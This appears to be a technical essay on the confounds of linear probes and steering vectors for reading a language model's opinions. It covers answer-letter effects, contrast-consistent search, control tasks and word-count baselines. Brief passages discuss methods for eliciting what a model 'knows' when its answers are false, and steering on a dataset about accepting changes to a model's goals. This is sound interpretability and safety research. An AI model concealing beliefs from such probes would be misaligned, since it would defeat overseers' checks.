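Contrastive activation addition (Panickssery et al.) makes the letter even easier to read, because it takes the activation at the answer letter itself. That activation starts as the model's vector for "A" or "B", and the layers then add to it.

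Panickssery and colleagues therefore also looked for "behavioral clustering", where activations separate by whether the answer shows the behaviour under study. This clustering appeared about a third of the way through the network. For refusals in Llama 2 7B Chat, it emerged suddenly at layer 10. Their steering vectors also changed open-ended answers, which have no letters to choose from, so the vectors must contain more than the answer letter.

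They mention randomising the letters for two benchmark tests, but not for the pairs that produced the vectors. How much this matters depends on how strong the letter is. Suppose it is k times as strong as stance, and the pro answer is A in a share q of the pairs. By the same calculation as for the rent-cap probe, a difference-of-means probe has

score = s + k²(2q − 1)·l

with s and l now equal to +1/2 or −1/2. If k is 10 and q is 60 percent, the letter counts 20 times as much as stance. Even at 50.5 percent, the two count equally.

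Tossing a coin to choose the order for each pair may not balance the orders closely enough. With 1,000 pairs, q typically misses one half by about 1.6 percentage points, and the letter would then count about three times as much as stance. Running every question in both orders makes q exactly one half. The strength of 10 is invented, and logistic regression should again do better, but exact balance takes only a second run.

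### Steering that works better for one letter

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to 40 datasets, including ones on making abortion illegal, opposing LGBTQ rights and being politically liberal. A typical item consists of a statement, a question about whether the model would say it, and the options "(A): No" and "(B): Yes". The researchers split the training items equally between the possible combinations of letter and answer word.

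They then added each vector to Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. For each test item, they recorded the model's score for the target answer minus its score for the opposite one. An item's steerability is the slope of this difference against the strength. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the target answer, and in several datasets this happened for almost half the items.

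Despite the balanced training data, steerability often depended on the letter or word of the target answer. In a dataset about accepting changes to the model's goals, steering worked better when the target answer was B. In one about self-awareness, it worked better when the target was A. Steering towards "yes" also tended to work better than steering towards "no". These features explained much of the variation between items in some datasets, but left most of it unexplained in others.

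If the parts of an activation added up, balanced data would have removed the letter from the vector. The vector may not contain the letter, but the model may still be easier to push towards one letter than the other. Tan and colleagues stress that this differs from an ordinary preference for a letter. Correcting for such a preference changes the model's starting point, but not how far the vector moves it. The problem also seems to lie more in the questions than in the model, since the datasets' steerability had a rank correlation of 0.77 between the two models.

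This is a good reason to calculate a probe's AUROC separately for items where the pro answer is A, B, "yes" or "no", because an average could hide that the probe works for only one of them. It does not mean that a probe built from the same data would misclassify answers, since steering and classification are different tasks.

### A direction that passes an order swap

The preference network in Kirin's experiment failed when the two replies swapped places. *Hidden Commitment* (Assefa and Cho, 2026) describes a direction that passes this kind of test. Assefa and Cho gave two small models, Qwen3.5-0.8B and Gemma 3 1B, a question and two documents with incompatible answers, such as 1922 and 1985 for the year of Irish independence. The models often answered from one document without mentioning the conflict.

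Assefa and Cho fitted a difference-of-means direction between answers taken from Document 2 and answers from Document 1. In Qwen, they used layer 13 and averaged over the tokens where the model states its answer. On held-out questions, Qwen's AUROC was 0.993 with the documents in their original order and 0.997 with the order swapped. Gemma's was 0.977 and 0.985. The signal in Qwen was much weaker at the end of the prompt, so the direction mainly detects a choice the model is already stating.

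The direction also affects which document Qwen uses to answer. Adding it to Qwen's activations raised the share of answers based on Document 2 from 51.5 to 74.7 percent, and subtracting it lowered the share to 32.2 percent. A random direction had almost no effect.

The swap rules out the possibility that the direction was detecting which answer was true. This was a serious confound because the benchmark always puts the original answer in the first document and the conflicting one in the second. A direction that detected truth would have ranked the answers backwards after the swap. However, the 128 training questions produced 235 training examples, so the training data must have included both orders. The result therefore doesn't show that a direction fitted on one order would work on the other.

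Whether the swap also rules out position depends on what the labels mean. If "Document 2" always means the document that comes second, the label is tied to position, and a probe that detects only position passes perfectly.

An audit of a second readout, based on about 156 individual neurons, suggests that it tracks where the answer sits, and Assefa and Cho call it "position-keyed". Its average was −1.29 for answers from the document in first place and +5.01 for answers from the one in second place. After the documents were swapped, the averages were −0.60 and +4.05, so the sign stayed with the place. The model followed Document 2 in 50 percent of cases before the swap and 52 percent after, so it was not choosing the second document every time. The neuron-level score has a correlation of 0.88 with the main direction, which may therefore depend on place too.

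A probe that reads only position is good enough for detecting which document a model used, but it would be useless for detecting stance, because the pro answer can be in either position. An order test for an opinion probe therefore has to keep the label with the content, so that "Favour" counts as pro wherever it appears. A position-only probe would then have an AUROC near 1 in one order, near 0 in the other, and about 0.5 when the two are combined.

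## Do probes trained without labels avoid the problem?

A labelled probe learns whatever separates the statements a researcher marked pro from those marked con. Probes that need no labels are appealing for finding a model's own opinions, since nobody has a reliable list of the statements a model agrees with. The best-known method is contrast-consistent search (CCS). *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced it to find what a model treats as true even when its answers are false.

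### How contrast-consistent search works

The researcher writes out a question with each answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the last token's activation for each text. One of the texts is true, but the researcher doesn't need to know which.

The most obvious difference between the two activations is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". Burns and colleagues therefore subtract the average activation of all the yes texts from each yes text, and do the same for the no texts. To see what this removes, write the activation as

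a = question part + e·E + e·t·T

Here e is +1 for a yes ending and −1 for a no ending, and t is +1 if the correct answer is yes and −1 if it is no. The product e·t is +1 when the completed text is true. E is the direction for the ending, and T is the direction for truth. Since e is the same throughout each group, subtracting the group's mean removes e·E. Variation along T remains if the correct answer is yes for some questions and no for others.

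CCS then trains a linear probe that gives each text a probability p of being true. For each question, the loss is

[p(yes) + p(no) − 1]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The squared bracket is the consistency term, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 every time, so the confidence term pushes one of the two probabilities towards zero. The probe's answer to a question is yes if the average of p(yes) and 1 − p(no) is above 0.5.

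The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues try both options and keep the more accurate one, so their evaluation uses labels for this one choice.

They hoped that few features other than truth would satisfy both terms, and their results were encouraging. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS got 71.2 percent of questions right, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers, after a correction for favouring one answer, and 83.7 percent for a probe trained with labels. In one model, UnifiedQA, a prompt full of wrong answers cut the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent.

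### Any way of answering will do

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that truth is not special in this respect. Take any feature h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question mentions an animal. Now define a probe by

p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h

The two probabilities always add up to 1, and one of them is 0, so both terms of the loss are zero, the lowest possible value. The probe's answer to each question is the average of h and 1 − (1 − h), which is h. It therefore classifies every question that mentions an animal as yes and every other question as no.

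All 2ⁿ ways of answering n yes-or-no questions have zero loss. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can produce every set of answers, or that training would find it. But when there are far fewer questions than activation dimensions, a linear probe can usually fit almost any balanced set of answers.

The construction combines the feature with the ending. Suppose half the questions have the word "Banana" attached and the other half "Shed", with the same word in both versions of a question. The table shows the probabilities three probes give.

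| What the probe detects | Banana, yes | Banana, no | Shed, yes | Shed, no | Consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ending alone | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Banana" alone | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "Banana" combined with the ending | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Subtracting the group means guards against the probe in the top row, but not against the one in the bottom row.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

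Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment on film reviews with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Each text ended by calling the review positive or negative, followed by "Banana" or "Shed" at random. CCS classified the reviews' sentiment well without the extra word, but adding it reduced that accuracy to about 50 percent. Across 50 runs that differed only in the probe's starting weights, many probes sorted the texts by "Banana" and "Shed" with 100 percent accuracy. Two other methods that use no labels, the first principal component of the pair differences and k-means clustering, also sorted by the extra word.

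A real opinion dataset would not have the word "banana" inserted at random, but quoted opinions are common in ordinary text. In the next experiment, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. After the review came "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", again at random, and then "I think it is", completed once with "positive" and once with "negative". All three methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This happened after one mention of her view in Chinchilla and T5-11B, but only after several in the instruction-tuned T5-FLAN-XXL.

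An opinion probe could fail the same way on a news article that quotes a senator. The researcher would see confident, consistent scores and might report the senator's opinion as the model's.

It is less clear that the probe found a representation of what Alice believes. Farquhar and colleagues point out that it may only detect whether the two words match, since "positive" after "Alice thinks it is positive" is a repetition. The prompt also says that everyone copies Alice, so the "I" in the text would most plausibly say whatever Alice said. Having Alice say that she "couldn't sit through it" would remove the repeated word, and dropping the claim that everyone copies her would test the other explanation.

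In a further experiment, the prompts implied Alice's opinion without stating it. The task was to choose the topic of a short text. In the worked examples, Alice was an anti-capitalist who answered wrongly when the topic was a company and correctly otherwise. On new texts about companies, almost half the CCS probes predicted Alice's wrong answer, though they did well on other topics. The other two methods mostly still gave the correct topic. These prompts had no repeated opinion word for a probe to match, but the completed text had the form "Alice says 'Choice 1'", so a probe that detected whether this sentence was true should also predict Alice's answer.

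### How can a shared word fool the probe?

"Banana" appears in both versions of a question, so a probe that detects it should have a high loss, as in the middle row of the table. Samuel Marks, co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*, raised this objection in an online discussion of the paper. Rohin Shah, one of the paper's authors, replied that the model represents the combination of "Banana" and the ending along a direction of its own. In symbols, the activation contains two extra parts:

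d·D + e·d·X

where d is +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". The part d·D is the same in both versions and is no use to CCS. But e·d·X has exactly the same form as the truth part, e·t·T, and subtracting the group means leaves both in place.

In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Marks (2024) calls this claim "absolutely bonkers" and describes trying to refute it. (Such a combination is called an XOR, and is true when exactly one of two things is true.) Marks took a set of statements about cities, some of which contained "not", and put "Alice:" before half of them and "Bob:" before the rest. Linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B detected almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present, although a model has no obvious reason to represent this. They still did after Marks centred the affirmative and negated statements separately, which stopped probes from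 detecting "not" itself. Marks concluded that Shah was right.

The effect may vary in strength. A reader who tried a similar combination in another model got at most 75 percent accuracy, which a probe can reach even if the model has no direction for the combination. In Marks's data, "not" lay along the first principal component, while its combination with the name became visible only from the sixth onwards. Something so weak might hardly affect a probe trained with labels. CCS is more vulnerable because it removes the strongest difference between the paired texts and then looks for the strongest one left.

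### The strongest difference wins

Later work on the loss supports this description. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained CCS probes on Llama-2-7b with only one of the loss's two terms. On five datasets where the full method scored 87 to 100 percent, probes trained with only the confidence term scored 81 to 100 percent. Probes trained with only the consistency term, which was the main reason to expect CCS to find truth, scored 60 to 70 percent. Schouten and Bloem show that the confidence term pulls the probe towards the directions along which the activations vary most.

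*Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) notes that probes trained without labels depend on the wanted feature being the most salient difference within the pairs, not just on the feature being present.

Experiments also weakened the hope that only a few directions would qualify. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) trained a series of CCS probes, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones. After 20 rounds, accuracy had fallen only slightly. On some easy datasets, even random directions averaged 75 percent accuracy, partly because the researcher can flip the answers of any probe that scores below 50 percent. Burns replied that going from 75 to 95 percent cuts errors by a factor of five, and that many of the 20 directions might sort the texts in nearly the same way. Both points seem fair.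 But Roger also found that the loss on new questions was sometimes above 0.2, which is the loss of a probe that outputs 0.4 for every input. Such probes had overfitted their training data and were barely consistent on new questions.

Schouten and Bloem also found a competing feature that nobody had deliberately added. COPA is a set of questions about which of two options is the more likely cause or effect of an event. For "The host served dinner to his guests", the options are that the guests were gracious and that they went hungry. CCS typically did little better than chance on COPA. The strongest direction that took opposite values in the two versions of a question tracked whether the answer was pleasant or unpleasant. The next strongest predicted the correct answer 70 percent of the time.

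Their method provides a useful check because it ranks all such directions by strength. If one direction is much stronger than the rest, this suggests that the pairs isolate a single feature. If several have similar strength, the pairs differ in more than one way, and CCS may find any of those directions. The check can't identify the feature, though. If the correct answer were always the pleasant one, truth and tone would form one strong direction, and the dataset would appear to isolate a single feature.

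### Normalising within clusters

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, tried to remove distractors before training the probe. They average the yes and no activations of each question, which cancels whatever depends on the ending and leaves the question part and d·D. A clustering algorithm then groups similar averages and should put the "Banana" and "Shed" questions in separate clusters. Finally, they subtract the group means within each cluster.

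Within the "Banana" cluster, d is always +1, so e·d·X is the same for every yes text and subtracting the mean removes it. The correct answer still varies within the cluster, so the information about truth remains. These are the accuracies on film reviews for Mistral-7B, in percent.

| Method | Random words | Random words, clustered | Alice's opinion | Alice's opinion, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
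| CCS | 53 | 77 | 56 | 77 |
| First principal component | 51 | 81 | 68 | 69 |
| Labelled probe | 94 | – | 85 | – |

The repair clearly works for random words, although it closes only part of the gap to the labelled probe. With Alice, it improves CCS but not the principal component.

Laurito and colleagues also found that Alice's opinion affected the probes less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. In Mistral-7B, most CCS probes were near chance on the reviews, but only a few followed her opinion. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the anti-capitalist result in any of the three models they tried. The risk that a probe picks up a quoted speaker's opinion therefore seems real but dependent on the model and the prompt.

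Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that clustering can't separate the model's knowledge from that of a character the model is imitating. On a set of tricky factual claims, CCS scored 66 percent with a plain prompt and 76 percent when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith. Clustering changed neither figure by more than one percentage point.

### Political claims and questions without an answer

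Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, test a wider range of methods on more realistic data, including political statements. Besides CCS and principal components, they try prompting methods and a probe trained with labels on the much easier task of comparing numbers. They use Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, before any training as assistants.

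Another test used school maths problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. A speaker's opinion was again the most damaging distraction. When the prompt mentioned that a professor agreed with one solution, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

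The political data came from LIAR, a collection of statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each statement has a label for accuracy and an unrelated one for political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method correctly tracked leaning. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, nearly every method still tracked leaning more closely than accuracy. This included the probe trained with labels from number comparisons, so using labels from another task didn't prevent the problem. Part of the reason may be that an 8-billion-parameter model lacks the information to judge whether many of these statements are true, whereas their leaning is evident from the wording.

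Canavan and colleagues then mixed maths solutions with claims about what the law or society should be like, which have no correct answer. A good method would give these claims middling scores and save its extreme scores for the maths. They measured this as

relative confidence = ½·Var(maths) / Var(both sets mixed equally)

where Var is the variance of the scores. The value is 50 percent if the two sets have identical scores, and approaches 100 percent if the political scores all sit close to the average for maths. Every method without labels for the task stayed below 60 percent, even though some separated correct from incorrect maths with an AUROC above 0.8. If both sets have the same average score, 60 percent means that the maths scores are only about 1.2 times as spread out as the political ones. An extreme score on a political claim is therefore poor evidence that the model holds a firm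 view on it.

None of the repairs was reliable. Clustering made no appreciable difference to CCS or principal components when a professor's opinion was in the prompt. Combining many principal components into one score worked better on LIAR, where these ensembles were the only methods whose scores didn't track political leaning more closely than accuracy, but they still gave extreme scores to political claims. Adding the labelled number comparisons to the CCS loss helped only sometimes.

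### From yes and no to pro and con

The obvious way to use CCS for opinions is to replace the yes and no texts with pro and con statements. CCS then subtracts each group's mean, which removes whatever distinguishes all the pro statements from all the con statements. If "not" is always on the con side, this removes its constant effect, which is an advantage over the rent-cap probe. But it also removes the text's stance, so CCS can't detect stance.

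A feature survives if it goes with the pro side on some proposals and the con side on others. The model's agreement, political camp and tone can all vary this way. For example, the pro side is left-wing on rent caps and right-wing on a border wall. The LIAR results suggest that camp would often be the strongest of these features. If the model leans left, camp and agreement will also nearly coincide, so a probe for one will look like a probe for the other.

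Clustering could make the problem worse. Statements about the same proposal would probably end up in the same cluster, and the model's view of that proposal is the same for all of them. Subtracting the cluster's means would then remove agreement, which the researcher wanted to keep.

Adding "Yes" and "No" to each statement avoids some of this. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, do so with pairs of harmful and safe statements about social groups, in 16 models. They ask whether a CCS probe accepts one statement of a pair and rejects the other. Their contradiction index is

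p(safe, yes)·p(harmful, yes) + p(safe, no)·p(harmful, no)

It is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. Some pairs differ only by the word "not". As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replace "not" with the meaningless "ttt", which worsened the scores for models that had separated harmful from safe statements well.

The control rules out a probe that reacts to any extra word in that position, but not one that relies on "not", which would also do worse once the word was gone. The other pairs, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields", are more useful because neither statement depends on "not". But the harmful statement also has a more negative tone. A fairer set would include harmful statements that sound kind ("Women are too gentle for the strain of leadership") and safe ones that sound grim ("Prejudice has ruined the careers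 of many capable women").

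## What do control tasks and selectivity show, and what do they miss?

A flexible probe can fit almost any set of labels, so high accuracy alone is weak evidence about what the activations encode. A control task measures this flexibility by training the same kind of probe on meaningless labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the idea in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, which assigns each word in a sentence to one of 45 categories, such as noun or verb.

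They drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. If "dog" drew "adverb", it counted as an adverb in every sentence. A probe can get these tags right only by working out which word an activation belongs to and remembering the word's tag. Because words recur, this also works on sentences outside the training data. They then define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

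The table shows their results, in percent, for ELMo, an early language model.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The four probes were about equally accurate on the real tags, but the larger networks learned the random tags almost as well. Low selectivity means a probe could have reached its accuracy largely by memorising, but it doesn't show that the probe did so or that the activations lack the property.

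The larger networks also often mislabelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, a mistake the linear probe made less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the networks combined two clues, the final "s" and the word's place in a name. An opinion probe with hidden layers could combine "not" and "legal" in the same way. If it did, its success on the four cannabis sentences would not show that the model itself had combined the two words.

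### Does control accuracy belong to the probe?

Hewitt and Liang write that only the probe can learn a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) dispute this in *Probing via Prompting*. They compared two ordinary probes with a method that trains a prefix, a series of vectors placed before the input, so that GPT-2 itself outputs the tag. They also ran all three methods on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing about language.

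| Method | GPT-2, real tags | GPT-2, random tags | Selectivity | Untrained copy, real tags | Untrained copy, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained prefix | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Neural network | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Logistic regression | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

The prefix ranks worst of the three methods by selectivity, but it seems to learn the least by itself, since on the untrained copy it barely beat always guessing the most common tag (12.6 percent). Every method's accuracy on the random tags also fell when the untrained copy replaced the trained model, so that accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe.

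Control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe, but selectivity is still a useful measure of how easily a given probe can memorise from given activations. Hewitt and Liang use it this way when they compare layers. Their linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but its selectivity was lower (26.0 against 31.4). The probe may therefore have done better on the first layer only because words are easier to identify there.

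Voita and Titov (2020) propose a different measure in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. Suppose a sender has the activations and their labels, a receiver has only the activations, and the sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. The sender transmits a first batch without compression. Both sides then train the same probe on that batch, use it to compress the next batch, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With t₁ labels in the first batch and K possible labels, the total is

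code length = t₁·log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(correct label)

where the sum runs over all later labels and p is the probability that the current probe gives. If the activations make the labels easy to learn, the probe becomes accurate early and the code is short. Labels that the probe has to memorise one by one cost more.

At ELMo's input layer, a neural network was more accurate on random tags than on real ones (96.3 against 93.7 percent), so its selectivity was negative. Yet the code for the random tags was much longer, at 302 kilobits against 173. Across ten probe designs, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, but the code for the random tags was never shorter. These ten comparisons used a related code that also counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights. Code length therefore seems to be the more reliable measure of memorising.

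### From words to paired statements

Belinkov points out that it is unclear how to apply control tasks to properties of whole sentences. A statement in an opinion dataset usually occurs only once, whereas words recur. Different ways of randomising the labels of pro and con pairs also test different things.

| Control | What it preserves | What it destroys | Accuracy on new statements |
|---|---|---|---|
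| Shuffle labels across all statements | The total number of pro and con labels | Every link between labels and content, and the pairing, since both members of a pair can become "pro" | About 50% |
| Flip pro and con at random within each pair | One pro and one con label in every pair | The link between labels and anything that separates the two sides | About 50% |
| Give each issue one random label | Whatever statements on an issue have in common | Any difference in label between the two sides | High on issues in the training data, about 50% on others |
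| Flip all the labels of randomly chosen issues | Words and arguments that separate the sides within an issue | Whatever separates pro from con in the same way on every issue | Can be above 50% on issues in the training data, about 50% on others |

Shuffling labels across all statements is the most common control and the least informative. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) trained probes to detect whether two countries share a border. With shuffled labels, accuracy was between 49 and 52 percent for all six models, so selectivity was roughly accuracy minus 50. A probe on Word2Vec, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context, had a selectivity of 36 points, as high as most of the others.

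Shuffled labels are more informative when the researcher scores the probe on its training statements. But the result then measures only how much the probe can memorize, as with Frank's 48 prompts.

Giving each issue one control label is closest to Hewitt and Liang's design, because issues recur across examples as words do in theirs. The probe will probably do well on this task, since activations carry a lot of information about topic. That result matters for the stance probe only if the real labels are uneven across issues.

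The last control in the table tests whether a probe has learned a separate word list for each issue. In the earlier topic example, the gap between pro and con scores on a training issue was |S|² + |D_t|²/K, where S is what separates the sides on all K issues and D_t what separates them only on issue t. With the flipped labels, the average gap is

(|S|² + |D_t|²)/K

Subtracting this from the real gap removes D_t and leaves (1 − 1/K)·|S|². If the difference is close to zero, the probe relies on the vocabulary of individual issues. A held-out topic test checks much the same thing without random labels. Neither method can show whether S is stance, because a "not" that always appears on the con side is also part of S.

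### A p-value from flipped pairs

Flipping labels within pairs also gives a permutation test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a score as high as the real one.

1. Train the probe and record its accuracy on held-out pairs.
2. Toss a coin for every pair, in both the training and the test data, and swap its two labels if it lands heads.
3. Retrain the probe on the new labels and record its accuracy on them.
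4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.

If b of B random labellings give an accuracy at least as high as the real one, then

p = (b + 1)/(B + 1)

If none of 999 labellings matches the real score, p is 0.001. The test needs enough pairs, because n pairs allow only 2ⁿ labellings. Swapping every label reverses the probe but leaves its accuracy unchanged, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/2ⁿ. With five pairs, p cannot fall below 0.06, while 16 pairs are plenty.

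Pairs are the right unit only if they are independent. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) trained probes on 25 reasoning tasks and found that a probe worked better on other tasks of the same type, such as arithmetic or logic, than on tasks of a different type. The 600 comparisons were not independent, because each task appeared in 48 of them, so Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled the types across the 25 tasks instead of shuffling the comparisons. None of 100,000 shuffles produced as large a difference (p < 0.00001).

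An opinion dataset may have 40 pairs on each of ten issues, with similar phrasing across the pairs on each issue. Flipping the labels of all 40 pairs on an issue together is then safer. That leaves 1,024 possible labellings and a smallest p-value of about 0.002.

### An excellent score for the wrong feature

Suppose a test set has 500 pro and 500 con statements. The word "not" appears in 490 of the con statements and 10 of the pro statements, and the training data has the same pattern. A probe that detects only "not" gets 98 percent right. Retrained on labels flipped at random within pairs, it gets 52 percent, which is consistent with chance. Its selectivity is 46 points, and a permutation test with 999 labellings would very probably give p = 0.001.

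The probe scores very well on these measures, yet it misclassifies all 20 mismatched items. Selectivity didn't reveal this because random labels remove the correlation with "not" as thoroughly as the correlation with stance. The probe learned a simple rule that holds for nearly all the data rather than memorising it, and selectivity can't distinguish one such rule from another.

Comparing probes by selectivity could even favour the wrong one. A probe that detects stance with only 80 percent accuracy would have a selectivity of about 30 points. Code length has the same weakness. If a probe learns the rule about "not" from ten uncompressed labels and then gives each verdict a probability of 98 percent, all 1,000 labels can be encoded in about 150 bits. The stance probe would need about 725 bits, even if it also learned all it could from ten labels.

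### Shuffling within groups

A small change makes random labels sensitive to a confound. Mehrafarin and Konstas had a language model write out its reasoning step by step and recorded an activation at every token. They copied each activation into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately, and labelled the activation by whether that answer was correct. Their probes predicted this label from the activation alone.

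Success was more common for activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position. Mehrafarin and Konstas used two controls. One gave all the activations at a position the same random label, much as Hewitt and Liang had done with words. The other shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, so each position kept its success rate. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the 25 tasks.

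| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The bottom row estimates the score a probe could get from position alone. It is only slightly above chance, so position explains little of the real score. But the control tests only for position. If some kinds of word were more likely to lead to success, a probe that detected the kind of word would still score higher than the control.

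The same method works for "not" if we shuffle the pro and con labels separately within the 500 statements that contain "not" and the 500 that don't. Of the statements with "not", 490 still have the label "con", so a probe that detects only "not" scores 98 percent again.

| Labels | Accuracy of the "not" probe | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 98% | – |
| Flipped at random within pairs | 52% | 46 points |
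| Shuffled among statements with "not" and among those without | 98% | 0 points |

Low selectivity means that the dataset can barely separate stance from a surface feature such as "not". Even a selectivity of 0 doesn't prove that the probe relies on that feature. A perfect stance probe would score 100 percent on the real labels, but if a control probe could reach 98 percent by using "not", the selectivity would be only 2 points. The method also requires the researcher to name the feature in advance and to divide a feature that comes in degrees, such as tone, into bands.

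### A classifier that sees only the words

Another way to check for confounds is to train a classifier on the text without using the language model. The classifier usually counts the words, or short sequences of words or letters, in each statement and gives each word or sequence a weight. It should use the same training and test statements as the probe.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026), a classifier based on simple word counts sorted questions into six levels of cognitive difficulty with 73 percent accuracy, where chance is 16.7 percent. A probe with 70 percent accuracy on that task would be far above chance but less accurate than the word-count classifier.

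Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls the score of such a classifier the floor and measures how much of the remaining room a probe covers:

(probe's accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor)

Garg recalculated several published results this way. For Marks and Tegmark's true and false statements, the floor is 46 percent on the statements about cities but 99 percent on statements like "x is larger than y", because the number words predict the answer. Accuracy within the number dataset therefore shows very little. Transfer is more informative. When Garg trained the word classifier on both kinds of number comparison and tested it on Spanish translations, it got 49 percent right. The published probes got 97 percent, closing 94 percent of the gap between the floor and perfect accuracy.

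Errors can be as useful as scores for working out what a probe relies on. A word classifier trained on "larger than" statements got every "smaller than" statement wrong, because the number words that went with true statements in training went with false ones in the test. The published probe for LLaMA-2-13B got 7 percent right on the same test, so it was probably relying on something similar. The probe for the 70B model got 55 percent.

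Garg's results for user attributes are the closest to opinion probing. Published probes had detected a user's age, gender, education and social class from Llama-2-Chat's activations with 94 to 98 percent accuracy. A word classifier reached 92 to 98 percent on the same conversations, which language models had written while playing users with those attributes. Its accuracy fell to between 76 and 90 percent when it was trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama-2-Chat's, so it had partly learned GPT-3.5's style. Many opinion datasets also consist of statements written by a single model. Researchers could check for this problem by having a second model write the test set.

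### The model's input vectors

A language model assigns each token a fixed vector, its input embedding, before the first layer. A probe on these embeddings is a stricter baseline than word counts because words with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. Unlike a word counter, the probe can connect "dreadful" in the training statements with "appalling", which appears only in the test statements. The baseline should average the embeddings of all the tokens in a statement, since the last token may be a full stop.

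In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) used a probe to identify parts of speech from features of layer 30 of LLaMA-3-8B. Its accuracy was 88 percent, compared with 54 percent on Hewitt and Liang's control task, which assigns each word a random tag. They conclude from this 34-point gap that word identity plays a minor role. But a probe on the input embeddings, which contain no information about context, also reached 88 percent. Most of the probe's accuracy therefore seems to be achievable from the word alone, even though selectivity is high.

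The two results are compatible because random tags test whether the probe can learn arbitrary facts about words, while the embeddings test whether ordinary facts about words are enough to do the task. The second question is the important one for a confounded opinion probe.

Comparing the scores of two separate probes can still underrate a layer, because the layer may have lost some information about words while gaining information about context. Conditional probing, which Garg also discusses, avoids this by training one probe on the baseline features and another on those features plus the activations. The second probe's improvement over the first measures what the activations add.

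### Why beating word counts is neither necessary nor sufficient

If supporters in a dataset always write "legal" and opponents always write "banned", a word classifier scores 100 percent. A probe that detects real stance can only tie with it, so the dataset can't show whether a probe detects stance or just those words. Garg therefore concludes that the results on user attributes neither establish nor rule out that the model represents those attributes.

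A probe can beat a word-count classifier and still rely on a confound that word counts don't capture. For example, the classifier is at chance on the city statements, so any probe that scores above chance beats it. Yet when Marks and Tegmark trained a LLaMA-2-70B probe on the affirmative city statements, it got only 37 percent of the negated ones right. It may have been detecting the association between city and country, which word counts can't measure for pairs outside the training data.

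A probe may also pick up the model's uncertainty. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) describes a probe that predicts whether a model is sensitive to misleading shortcuts in physics problems. Its AUROC was 0.11 higher than a word classifier's, but only 0.033 higher than that of a simple predictor based on the model's uncertainty (95 percent interval −0.074 to +0.141). Adding activations to a combination of predictors that didn't use them raised the AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, but the interval for that gain also included zero, just barely. An opinion probe could have the same problem if one side's arguments are more predictable to the model.

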